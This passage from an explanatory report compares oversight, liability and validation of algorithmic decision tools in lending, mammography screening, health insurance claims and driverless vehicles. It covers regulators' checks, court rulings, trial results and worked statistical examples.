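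Insurance regulators take a similar position on suppliers. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026) reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators coordinate, holds that state insurance law applies in the same way whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) describes a presentation at the NAIC's August meeting that treated an insurer's ability to test, challenge and override a supplier's system as one measure of risk. The NAIC is also planning a registry of third-party data and models. Alston Privacy notes that the registry is not meant to work as a licence, so a listing would not show that a model is good.

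### Checks from outside

An organisation's own reviewers may be complacent or have too little power, so all four sectors also have some form of outside check. These checks vary widely in what they cover.

| Outside check | What reviewers examine | When | Who reviews | Their power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | The bank's controls, sometimes single models | Repeatedly, during use | Federal and state examiners | Confidential findings; orders against unlawful or unsafe practice |
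| US insurance examination | The insurer's conduct, including claim files | During use, on a schedule or after complaints | State insurance departments | Fines, corrective orders, action against the licence |
| FDA clearance of radiology software | The developer's evidence about the product | Before sale | FDA staff | Refusal; later, recalls |
| EU device certification | The product's documentation and the developer's quality system | Before sale, then regular audits | A notified body, usually a private company that the developer pays | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
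| EU vehicle type approval | The vehicle type and the maker's safety management system | Before sale, with later checks | A national approval authority | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |
| US vehicle self-certification | Compliance with equipment standards | The maker certifies before sale; the regulator may check afterwards | The maker, then the federal regulator | Recalls and fines |

Reviewers of medical devices examine the product closely but give little scrutiny to the organization that deploys it. For most radiology software, FDA clearance means the developer has shown that its product is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already legally on the market. FDA staff usually assess the developer's studies rather than run their own, and clearance doesn't require each hospital to repeat the studies on its own patients. Notified bodies continue to audit the developer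 after the product is sold, but they don't audit how hospitals use it.

In insurance, by contrast, an examiner can look at how an insurer treats its customers, but nobody outside the company has to approve a claims model before it starts to affect those customers. The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin sets expectations for governance, documentation, testing and oversight of suppliers, and about half the states have adopted it. In 2026, twelve states piloted a set of questions for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* points out that the supplement may indirectly reach outside claims administrators, because the insurer would have to question them in turn.

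Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the draft that the NAIC's working group planned to put forward for adoption in mid-November. The draft is stronger than a questionnaire in that examiners would ask for documents that support management's answers. Where an insurer relies on human review, they would also ask whether the reviewer is qualified and has real authority to reverse a decision. These questions resemble the bank regulators' criteria for expertise and standing, but apply to people who review single cases instead of whole models.

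The draft also has a weakness in how it covers insurance claims. It would let examiners leave out simpler models, such as standard regression formulas and fixed rules, because those models already receive oversight through insurers' rate filings. But rate filings are about prices, so they would not normally include a regression formula that predicts when a patient can leave a nursing facility. An examiner who excluded that formula on this ground could leave it with no outside review. Much depends on the individual examiner, because model type is only one factor under the draft and the exhibits are optional.

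Bank examiners see more than other reviewers because they can return year after year and follow a model from purchase to use. However, SR 26-2 is not binding and does not cover language-model agents. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the OCC is giving examiners a framework for reviewing AI, which may partly fill that gap.

The practice most worth copying into radiology is repeated examination of the hospitals that use AI tools, because a tool cleared for use can still fail in a particular hospital. Health insurance would benefit from checking tools before release, at least those that can end a patient's care. Requiring advance approval for every new version of a loan scorecard would be harder to justify, since lenders refit scorecards often and can reverse most wrongful refusals.

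### Self-certification and the Zoox exemption

In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. For automated driving, the authority also audits the manufacturer's processes for finding and controlling hazards, known as its safety management system. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and none yet tests how well an automated driving system drives.

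When companies certify their own vehicles, the regulator can disagree about whether those vehicles meet the standards. Zoox, an Amazon company that builds robotaxis without steering wheels, certified its own vehicle as compliant. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, read the standards differently and investigated. NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2025 when it granted an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied. Zoox could not charge for rides.

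In July 2026 NHTSA (2026) granted a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes, until 31 July 2028. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. Carrier Management (2026) lists some of the conditions:

- Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops.
- Its remote operators must be in the United States.
- It must publish maps of where the vehicles run.

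NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which may expand as the driving system matures. It can withdraw the whole exemption if it sees major safety problems. The law firm Hunton (2026) adds that Zoox still needs permission from the states, and that California requires several permits.

NHTSA gained control over Zoox's driving system through the conditions of an exemption, which Zoox needed because its vehicle lacked ordinary equipment. A company that puts a driving system of the same quality into a conventional car may need no federal exemption, leaving NHTSA with no exemption conditions to adjust. The agency can still investigate and press for a recall, but usually after something has gone wrong. In the same month as the exemption, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke.

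NHTSA hopes to replace this unintended effect of equipment law with performance standards for automated driving, and is funding an industry consortium to gather data for them. Hunton advises companies to use this chance to define the standards instead of waiting for NHTSA to impose them. That advice is useful to the companies, but it conflicts with Smakman and Davies's lesson that regulated companies should not design their own assurance methods.

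Other sectors could also grant permission in steps if evidence arrives before each new step. Crashes and stoppages of autonomous vehicles become known quickly, so a year of driving in one district gives some indication of how safely they will drive in the next, at least for common hazards. A hospital could likewise start using an AI tool in one clinic and wait for the results of follow-up tests before expanding its use. A health insurer that expanded its claims tool after six months without complaints would have learned very little about the tool's accuracy, unless outside doctors had also re-examined a sample of the denied claims.

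### When the maker of a score makes the decision

Companies sometimes disagree about which of them made a decision. In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a bank had refused a loan based on negative information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what information it had used in the score and how. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

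The case depended on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court of Justice had never interpreted the article before. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from either company. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have no duty under the article to explain it.

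Under the Court's "draws strongly" test, the score counted as the decision if the bank relied on it heavily enough. According to the German court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must inform the persons concerned* explains that SCHUFA therefore had to inform the applicant, even though the bank granted or refused the loan. The Court did not ban credit scores. Michalsons notes that it sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed the practice.

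Under the ruling, a bureau that supplies credit scores may be the decision-maker for one bank's applicants but not for another's, if the first bank treats the score as a strict cutoff and the second treats it as a minor factor. The bureau cannot know how each bank uses the score without asking, so it needs a contract that obliges lenders to tell it.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that calculates stop dates for a European health insurer, if the insurer's staff nearly always follow them. It seems less likely to apply to a developer that only licenses software, because SCHUFA itself produced a score about a named person. When a hospital runs a licensed tool on its own computers, the hospital produces the score without the developer. Under the ruling, the lender still has its own duties to the applicant.

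### Where liability falls

Responsibility for a system within an organisation is different from legal liability for the harm it causes. In lending, liability falls mainly on the lender. A US lender that breaks fair-lending law cannot defend itself by saying it bought the scorecard. The credit bureau has separate duties to keep its reports accurate. If a report contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it.

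An insurer is likewise liable for its own claims decisions, but a patient may recover far less than the harm she suffered. Federal law generally limits Americans insured through a private employer to the benefit the plan owed, plus legal costs in some cases. A patient injured because payment stopped a week too early might therefore recover the cost of that week's care but nothing for the injury. This limit weakens the insurer's legal incentive to be careful, which makes checks before the decision more important.

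A patient whose cancer goes unnoticed usually sues the radiologist and the hospital. A court will ask whether the radiologist read the images with reasonable skill, and agreeing with the AI is not a defence in itself. The hospital is generally liable for its employees and may also be at fault for using a tool carelessly. The patient can also try to sue the developer. FDA clearance generally does not block injury claims under state law, because the FDA has only compared the product with an earlier one.

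The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring claims against developers for physical harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. It covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it could help an injured patient or pedestrian but not a borrower wrongly refused credit.

Responsibility is often easier to assign with driverless taxis. Zoox told NHTSA that it develops the vehicle and the driving system, owns the fleet, and handles maintenance and remote guidance itself. A pedestrian hit by one of its cars has one obvious company to sue. If different companies built the car, wrote the software and ran the service, she might have to prove which of them was at fault.

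The UK has tried to settle in advance who is responsible when a vehicle drives itself. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is driving. On journeys without such a person, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. A separate 2018 law covers compensation. The motor insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim need not prove a fault in the software. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots of passenger services before then.

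Having the insurer pay first could work for other physical injuries, such as those from a missed cancer. It would be hard to apply to refused loans, because it is difficult to show that the applicant would have repaid and to put a price on what she lost.

### A claims system with a missing owner

The table below assigns the work for an invented health insurer that buys a tool for recommending when to stop paying for nursing-facility care.

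| Task | Who answers for it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the stated use | Head of claims | Chief medical officer |
| Build the model and test it on the supplier's data | Supplier | The insurer's validation lead, an actuary outside the claims department |
| Test it on the insurer's own patients before first use | Validation lead | Outside doctors, who re-examine a sample of files |
| Decide each case | The nurse or doctor who reviews the file | Medical director, who samples the decisions |
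| Give notice of updates | Supplier | Validation lead, who decides whether to retest |
| Suspend the tool | Chief medical officer | Board |
| Answer to patients and the state | Head of claims | State insurance department |
| Confirm that all this happens | Internal audit | Board |

The third task is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the supplier tests its model on patients from ten other insurers and finds that the predicted date is usually within two days of the correct one. The supplier's contract makes the customer responsible for checking that the tool suits local conditions. The insurer's purchasing team reads the test report and marks the tool as validated. Neither company has said anything false, but nobody has tested the tool on the insurer's own patients.

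Now suppose many of those patients live in rural areas where a home nurse takes five days to arrive. The supplier's patients mostly lived in cities and had a nurse the next day. The tool recommends stopping payment when a city patient could safely go home, which leaves the rural patients without care for four extra days. The supplier does not know about the nurse shortage, and the insurer does not know that the model depends on nurses being available.

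Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a user may not know about such risks. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several parties' work is combined. The rural patients are an example of the third. The paper is mainly about AI agents, but this part of its argument also applies to a simple regression formula. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and give suppliers duties in proportion to their knowledge and control. Their funder, Microsoft, is a supplier that might be given such duties.

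Until the law does something like that, the insurer can set up its own payment software so that the tool's dates have no effect unless the validation lead has signed a dated test of the tool on the insurer's own patients.

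## Validating a model against known outcomes

Before she can sign that test, the validation lead must decide what would show that a recommended date was right. Validators in every sector follow much the same steps. They fix the stated use, choose the outcome that counts as the truth, test the system on data from a later period and from other places, set the threshold at which an output triggers action, and try the system in practice. In credit scoring, radiology and insurance claims, they can, at least in principle, compare outputs with outcomes one case at a time. This is easiest in lending, where the bank eventually learns whether each borrower repaid.

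In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators divide validation into three components. One of these, a review of conceptual soundness, covers a model's design, including its assumptions, its data and its developers' judgements. Suppose a scorecard uses the number of reminder letters a customer has received. It will predict default very well on past loans, but nobody receives a reminder before getting the loan. A reviewer can catch this by reading the list of inputs, without any calculations. If a model is too complicated to assess from theory, reviewers can measure which inputs drive its outputs or compare it with other models.

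Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, and ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs well as products, customers and markets change. If the results fall outside the bank's own limits, the bank may have to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Regulators give no figures for these limits, so a validator should write them down before seeing any results, because it is easy to excuse a disappointing number afterward.

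### Ranking and calibration

For a loan scorecard, the outcome is default, which many lenders define as a payment at least 90 days late. The lender also has to choose how long to track each loan. Counting defaults over 12 months gives results sooner than counting them over 24, but misses loans that default in the second year. Even with a 12-month period, a test in October 2026 can only use loans made by October 2025.

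Developers usually test a scorecard on loans held back from the period used to build it. This out-of-sample test shows whether the scorecard fits only the borrowers in the development data. An out-of-time test uses loans from a later period and is harder to pass because the economy and the mix of applicants have changed. SR 26-2 mentions both tests. A test on borrowers from another region is often harder still, and a lender that plans to expand there needs one.

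These tests can measure ranking and calibration. Ranking is how well the scorecard puts riskier applicants above safer ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how well the estimated risks match the actual default rates. If a scorecard is well calibrated, about 4% of the loans with an estimated risk of 4% default.

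In an invented example, a bank predicts that 400 of its 10,000 loans (4%) will default, but 520 (5.2%) do. To see whether this could be bad luck, the validator calculates the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the count. It is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20. The gap of 120 defaults is about six times that, which is far too large to put down to chance.

The formula assumes that borrowers default independently. If a large employer closes, hundreds may default together, and the number of defaults then varies by much more than 20. The validator can therefore rule out bad luck on individual loans, but not a downturn across the town. She has to look at which loans defaulted to tell whether the scorecard is wrong or the economy has changed.

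A scorecard can rank borrowers well and still be badly calibrated. If the bank multiplies every estimate by 1.3, the predicted rate rises from 4% to the correct 5.2%, but every applicant keeps the same place in the ranking, so the AUC doesn't change. A validator who reported only the AUC would have missed the 120 extra defaults. Conversely, a scorecard that gave every applicant a risk of 5.2% would predict the total correctly but wouldn't help the bank choose between applicants. Validators therefore usually check calibration separately within bands of risk, such as each tenth of borrowers from safest to riskiest.

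Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the model's stated use. A lender that always refuses the riskiest tenth of applicants mainly needs good ranking. A lender that refuses everyone with an estimated risk above 10%, or uses the estimates to set interest rates and reserves, also needs good calibration. If true risks are 1.3 times the estimates, a 10% cutoff lets in applicants with a true risk of up to 13%.

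### What the test leaves out

The 10,000 loans include no refused applicants. This matters most if the bank wants to lower its standards or replace the scorecard, because either change would bring in people unlike its present customers. If the bank uses the old scorecard to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, a method called reject inference, those estimates are not independent evidence about the new scorecard. The validator should report results for accepted customers separately from any figure that includes inferred outcomes.

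Credit bureau records give lenders limited evidence of how refused applicants would have repaid. If a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere, the records may show whether she repaid that loan. But she may have paid a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and applicants who found no other lender have no such record.

Lenders can get better evidence by approving a random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse, as Monedo did in Spain. Suppose a bank normally refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, and each year 3,000 applicants have estimates between 10% and 15%. It lends to 300 of them, chosen at random. If their average estimate is 12%, the bank should expect 36 defaults, with a standard error of about 6. If 60 default, the scorecard badly underestimates risk in this group. The bank loses money on some of these loans, and some borrowers are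 left with debts they can't repay, so it makes sense to keep the loans small. The experiment also doesn't measure the default rate among applicants with an estimated risk of 40%, whom the bank would never approve, even at random.

### Sensitivity, specificity and rare diseases

Radiologists use different measures because most tests lead to a yes-or-no answer. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, so it estimates the chance that a woman called back after screening has it.

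A tool's positive predictive value can fall sharply even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Developers often test a mammography tool on a collection of images with many cancers, because 10,000 ordinary screening images contain only about 60 cancers. The table compares an invented collection in which 30% of the women have cancer with a screening population in which 0.6% do. The tool has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both.

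| Among 10,000 women | Test collection, 30% with cancer | Screening, 0.6% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 3,000 | 60 |
| Flagged, with cancer | 2,700 | 54 |
| Flagged, without cancer | 350 | 497 |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 10% |

The tool is equally good in both columns, but screening includes so many healthy women that the 5% wrongly flagged far outnumber the women with cancer. Raising specificity from 95% to 98.5% would therefore help a great deal, cutting the number of healthy women flagged from 497 to about 149 and raising the predictive value to about 27%. A hospital that sees "89%" in a brochure should ask what share of the women in the test had cancer.

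### Which cancers count

The choice of outcome can change a model's measured accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on the images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Some of the researchers work for Google. The system's sensitivity was 0.913 when the study counted only cancers that the original screening had found. It was 0.541 when the study also counted cancers that appeared during the next 39 months, including those found at the following screening.

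Neither figure is the true sensitivity. The first leaves out every cancer that the radiologists missed, so it doesn't reflect whether the system found any of those. The second includes some cancers that were probably too small to see, or not yet there, when the woman had her X-ray. The longer follow-up does allow a fair comparison between the system and the radiologists. For the same women and the same outcome, the first radiologist to read the images had a sensitivity of 0.437 and a specificity of 0.952, slightly higher than the system's specificity of 0.943.

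### A threshold that stopped working

Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 screening sites in London in late 2023 and early 2024. Its results did not affect anyone's care, so this was a safe way to find mistakes. They had used images from around 2016 to set the threshold for flagging a woman. At one of the two services that run the sites, the system flagged 11.3% of women, while the first radiologist flagged 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

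The system ranked the new images as well as the old ones, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. But its scores had shifted, so the old threshold flagged many more healthy women. Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes, including newer X-ray machines and changes in how radiologists worked. There had been a warning in the older data, where the system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% on its older one.

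After about two weeks, they raised the threshold. The first service's rate fell to 6.7%, just within their limit of two percentage points above the first radiologist's rate. The second service's fell only to 10%, still more than five points above the first radiologist's. A hospital that had relied on the AUC would not have seen the problem until its recall clinic filled up. Thresholds need testing on recent images from the hospital's own machines, even if the system performed well elsewhere.

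Sometimes the model's ranking of cases is poor too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an independent test of a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Changing the threshold can't fix such a model, because at any setting it either misses many patients with sepsis or raises the alarm for many without it.

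A new software version can also shift the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one approved mammography tool. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the percentages were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A hospital that sends every image with the highest score to a second radiologist would need to retest that rule after the update.

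### What a trial adds

Tests on old images leave a gap similar to the bank's problem with refused applicants. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, point out that women whom only the AI would have flagged were not recalled at the time, so nobody knows what further tests would have found. Long follow-up fills part of this gap. Old images also can't show how radiologists act when they see the AI's output, which may help or mislead them.

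A randomised trial deals with both problems. It randomly assigns women to screening with or without AI, so the two groups should be alike apart from chance differences, and then follows what happens to them. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each set of images. In the other group, a tool called Transpara scored the images from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the images with a score of 10, and one read the rest.

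*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. With AI, they needed 61,248 readings instead of 109,692, or 44% fewer, and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or, in this trial, within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported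 screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it passed because the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes ratios above 1, which would mean an increase.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but the difference is hard to interpret. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the AI group's total was presumably 65 higher because some women in the control group had cancers that nobody had found yet.

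Finding those cancers early may save lives, but some of them might never have caused harm, and treating those means unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and overdiagnosed cancers are counted as successes in the sensitivity figure. MASAI provides good evidence that AI support found more cancers with much less reading. But Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether fewer women will die.

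### PRAIM and the radiologists who chose

Eisemann and colleagues' own study, PRAIM, was larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, with 119 radiologists and X-ray machines from five manufacturers. A tool called Vara tagged images it scored as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged an image normal but the tool scored it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Some of the researchers worked for the tool's maker.

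The radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the images tagged as normal and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for difficult cases. As a result, more of the cancers were in the group without AI. The team had to abandon its original analysis plan and adjust statistically for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists had read the images.

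| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 (adjusted) | 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 (adjusted) | 38.3 (adjusted) |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30% | 26% | 17.9% (adjusted) | 14.9% (adjusted) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not reported | Not reported |

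The adjustment reverses AI's apparent effect on recalls in PRAIM. Radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, but after the adjustment AI appeared to reduce recalls slightly. The adjustment is probably sound, because when the team applied the same method to a placebo comparison, in which AI should have made no difference, it found almost none. But readers still have to trust that the team identified everything that influenced the radiologists' choices about when to use AI. MASAI doesn't require that trust because it assigned the use of AI at random.

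PRAIM's strength is that it covered more varied conditions than MASAI, which tested one version of one tool at four sites. PRAIM shows a similar benefit across many radiologists and machines, over a period when the maker updated its AI models three times. It also shows that some outcomes remain unknown even in a study in real clinics. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and nobody will know how many of those women had cancer until the follow-up is complete.

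A hospital relying on either study has to compare its own stated use with the one in the study. In most of the United States, only one radiologist reads each mammogram. MASAI saved work mainly by dropping the second reading, so an American hospital can't expect the same saving, and its patients would get a different kind of screening from either group in the trial. Most other tools have no trial to rely on. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 paper on FDA-cleared devices, reports that 78% of them are for radiology and that very few have any linked prospective evaluation of patient outcomes.

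### Claims and the trouble with past decisions

An insurer has many past decisions but few known outcomes. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes claims systems that learn from historical claims to predict coverage decisions. It also cites a survey of 93 American health insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning for some purpose. Testing a claims system against the same kind of historical data measures how well it reproduces the past decisions of the insurer's staff.

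*A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that helps hospitals and doctors predict which of their claims an insurer will refuse. The study uses 678,881 billing lines sent to one American insurer between 2017 and 2024, and the model had an AUC of 0.865 when tested on later claims. The insurer's past denials are the right outcome to test against here because a billing office wants to know what the insurer will do, but the insurer could not use them to show that its own denials were correct.

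Some past denials were wrong. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover to mainly older Americans. HHS OIG sampled 250 refusals to approve care in advance and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. Coding experts reviewed all the files, and doctors reviewed some of the medical records. They concluded that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval and 18% of the refused requests for payment had met the coverage rules. In some cases, the insurer had applied its own stricter clinical criteria, and in others it had asked for more documents although the file already contained enough.

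A tool that reproduced the first group of denials perfectly would score 100% against the insurer's records but wrongly refuse 13 of every 100 patients it turned down. A better tool that approved those 13 would score lower. The errors may also affect some patients more than others. Bair (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that payment history reflects who had a specialist nearby and whose doctor knew how to fill in the forms, so a tool trained on it can turn those differences into a standard for what the insurer should pay.

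The same problem is less obvious in a tool that predicts recovery. The tool may learn from how long earlier patients stayed in a nursing facility, but some of those patients left because payment for their care had stopped. Their departure dates would then make early discharge look normal, even though nobody checked whether they were well enough to go home.

### What could serve as the truth instead

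Appeals provide outcomes from a second review of a case. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) uses the results of past external appeals to build a benchmark for forecasting appeals, to help patients. Appeals suit that purpose, but they are a bad guide to denials in general. In HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), insurers reversed 75% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed between 2014 and 2016. The later random samples found 13% and 18%. The two reports cover different years and don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to show how misleading appeals could be as a test set.

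For most insurers, the best substitute for known outcomes is probably blind re-review by clinicians. Outside doctors decide a random sample of files without knowing what the tool recommended or what the insurer decided. The sample should include approvals as well as denials, both to find wrongful approvals and so that the doctors can't assume every file was denied. The doctors should work from the full medical record, since a summary by the insurer or the tool may leave out why a patient needed another week of care.

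A weakness of validating a model against doctors' judgments is that doctors disagree. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* reports how 30 doctors rated 319 cases in which medical care might have harmed a patient. The median agreement between pairs of doctors, measured by kappa, was 0.26. Kappa is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

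To see what a kappa of 0.26 would mean in claims, suppose two doctors review the same 100 denials and each judges 20 of them wrong. By chance alone they would agree on 68, mostly because both accept the majority of denials. With a kappa of 0.26 they would agree on about 76, but only about 8 denials would appear on both lists of errors. The errors an insurer found would therefore depend heavily on which doctor it hired.

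Claims reviewers may agree more often than the doctors in that study, because they apply written coverage criteria while the doctors made broader judgements about harm. An insurer can check by giving the same files to two or three reviewers before it uses their verdicts to judge the tool. If they rarely agree, the insurer should first clarify its criteria. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since reviewers who share a mistaken rule can agree on the wrong verdict.

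The insurer can check whether patients went back to hospital, fell at home or died in the month after payment stopped. These outcomes don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. But a patient who returns to hospital might have done so even if payment had continued, and one who stays well may have paid for the second week of care herself. Health outcomes also don't show whether the policy covered the care, since a patient might benefit from a third week that her policy clearly excludes. It is therefore best to use blind re-review to test whether the tool applies the policy correctly, and health outcomes to test whether its predictions about recovery are safe.

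Motor insurers can check a model's settlement offers against final repair bills, but customers who take the money and never repair the car don't send one. If those customers tend to be the ones who received low offers, the insurer will underestimate how often its offers are too low.

### How little insurers have published

Published studies that check insurers' own claims tools against blind re-review or later health outcomes are hard to find. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* reports that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are. Some may have good evidence that they keep private, but patients and regulators can't assess it.

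A federal pilot called WISeR may produce some known outcomes. It began in January 2026 and will run for six years in six states. Companies in the programme use AI and clinicians to review requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare, such as keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Only a licensed clinician may recommend against payment. The companies receive a share of the savings from preventing care judged wasteful or inappropriate, which gives them a reason to refuse too much.

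Bair says Medicare will measure how often appeals succeed, how quickly and clearly the companies respond, whether patients use alternative services and whether they still have urgent needs. He would also measure pain, mobility, day-to-day function and quality of life, which billing records capture badly. Adding these seems right for knee surgery, because a patient who gives up and limps may generate no further claims and would look like a success in those records.

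### Which tests carry over

Testing on later and outside data works well for all these systems. The nursing-facility tool needs testing on recent patients in both rural areas and cities, and a motor claims tool needs testing on new car models, where a dented bumper may hide expensive sensors. The distinction between ranking and calibration also applies. A claims tool might correctly predict which patients will need the longest stays but still set every end date three days too early. SR 26-2's three components can also serve as a checklist elsewhere.

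Randomised trials can be used in other fields only where it is acceptable to withhold or vary the decision. The MASAI breast-screening trial was acceptable because at least one radiologist read every woman's images and nobody knew in advance which kind of screening was better. A bank shouldn't randomly refuse good applicants, and an insurer shouldn't randomly cut off covered care, but both can randomly approve some requests they would otherwise refuse.

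Suppose the insurer is about to stop paying for 1,000 nursing-facility patients on the dates its tool recommended, and its clinicians have agreed to those dates. It chooses 200 of the patients at random and pays for another week of their care, and it stops paying for the other 800 as planned. If 20% of the 800 return to hospital within a month but only 12% of the 200 do, the difference is about three times its standard error, and the insurer has strong evidence that the tool's dates are too early for some patients. It would have paid for 200 extra weeks of care to find a problem that its clinicians missed when they agreed to the dates.

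## Showing that rare failures are rare enough

Paying for an extra week of care for 200 patients can expose a problem because many patients return to hospital, but traffic deaths are much rarer. In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A developer could test a few driverless cars for years without a death and still not know whether they were safer than human drivers.

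Developers can't establish how safe a car is just by checking its decisions one at a time, as a lender checks loans against repayments, because most driving decisions have no single right answer. When a van pulls out, for example, braking and changing lanes may both be fine. Replaying recorded trips can also mislead, because the other drivers in the recording don't react to what the new software does. If the software brakes earlier than the car did on the recording, the driver behind carries on as before, and the replay may show a collision that a real driver would have avoided. Developers therefore have to judge a car largely by how often something goes wrong over a long distance.

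### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails at a rate of r per trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it completes n of them without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below r needs enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

For small r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/r trials without a failure. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of r or more would pass a test this long at most one time in 20.

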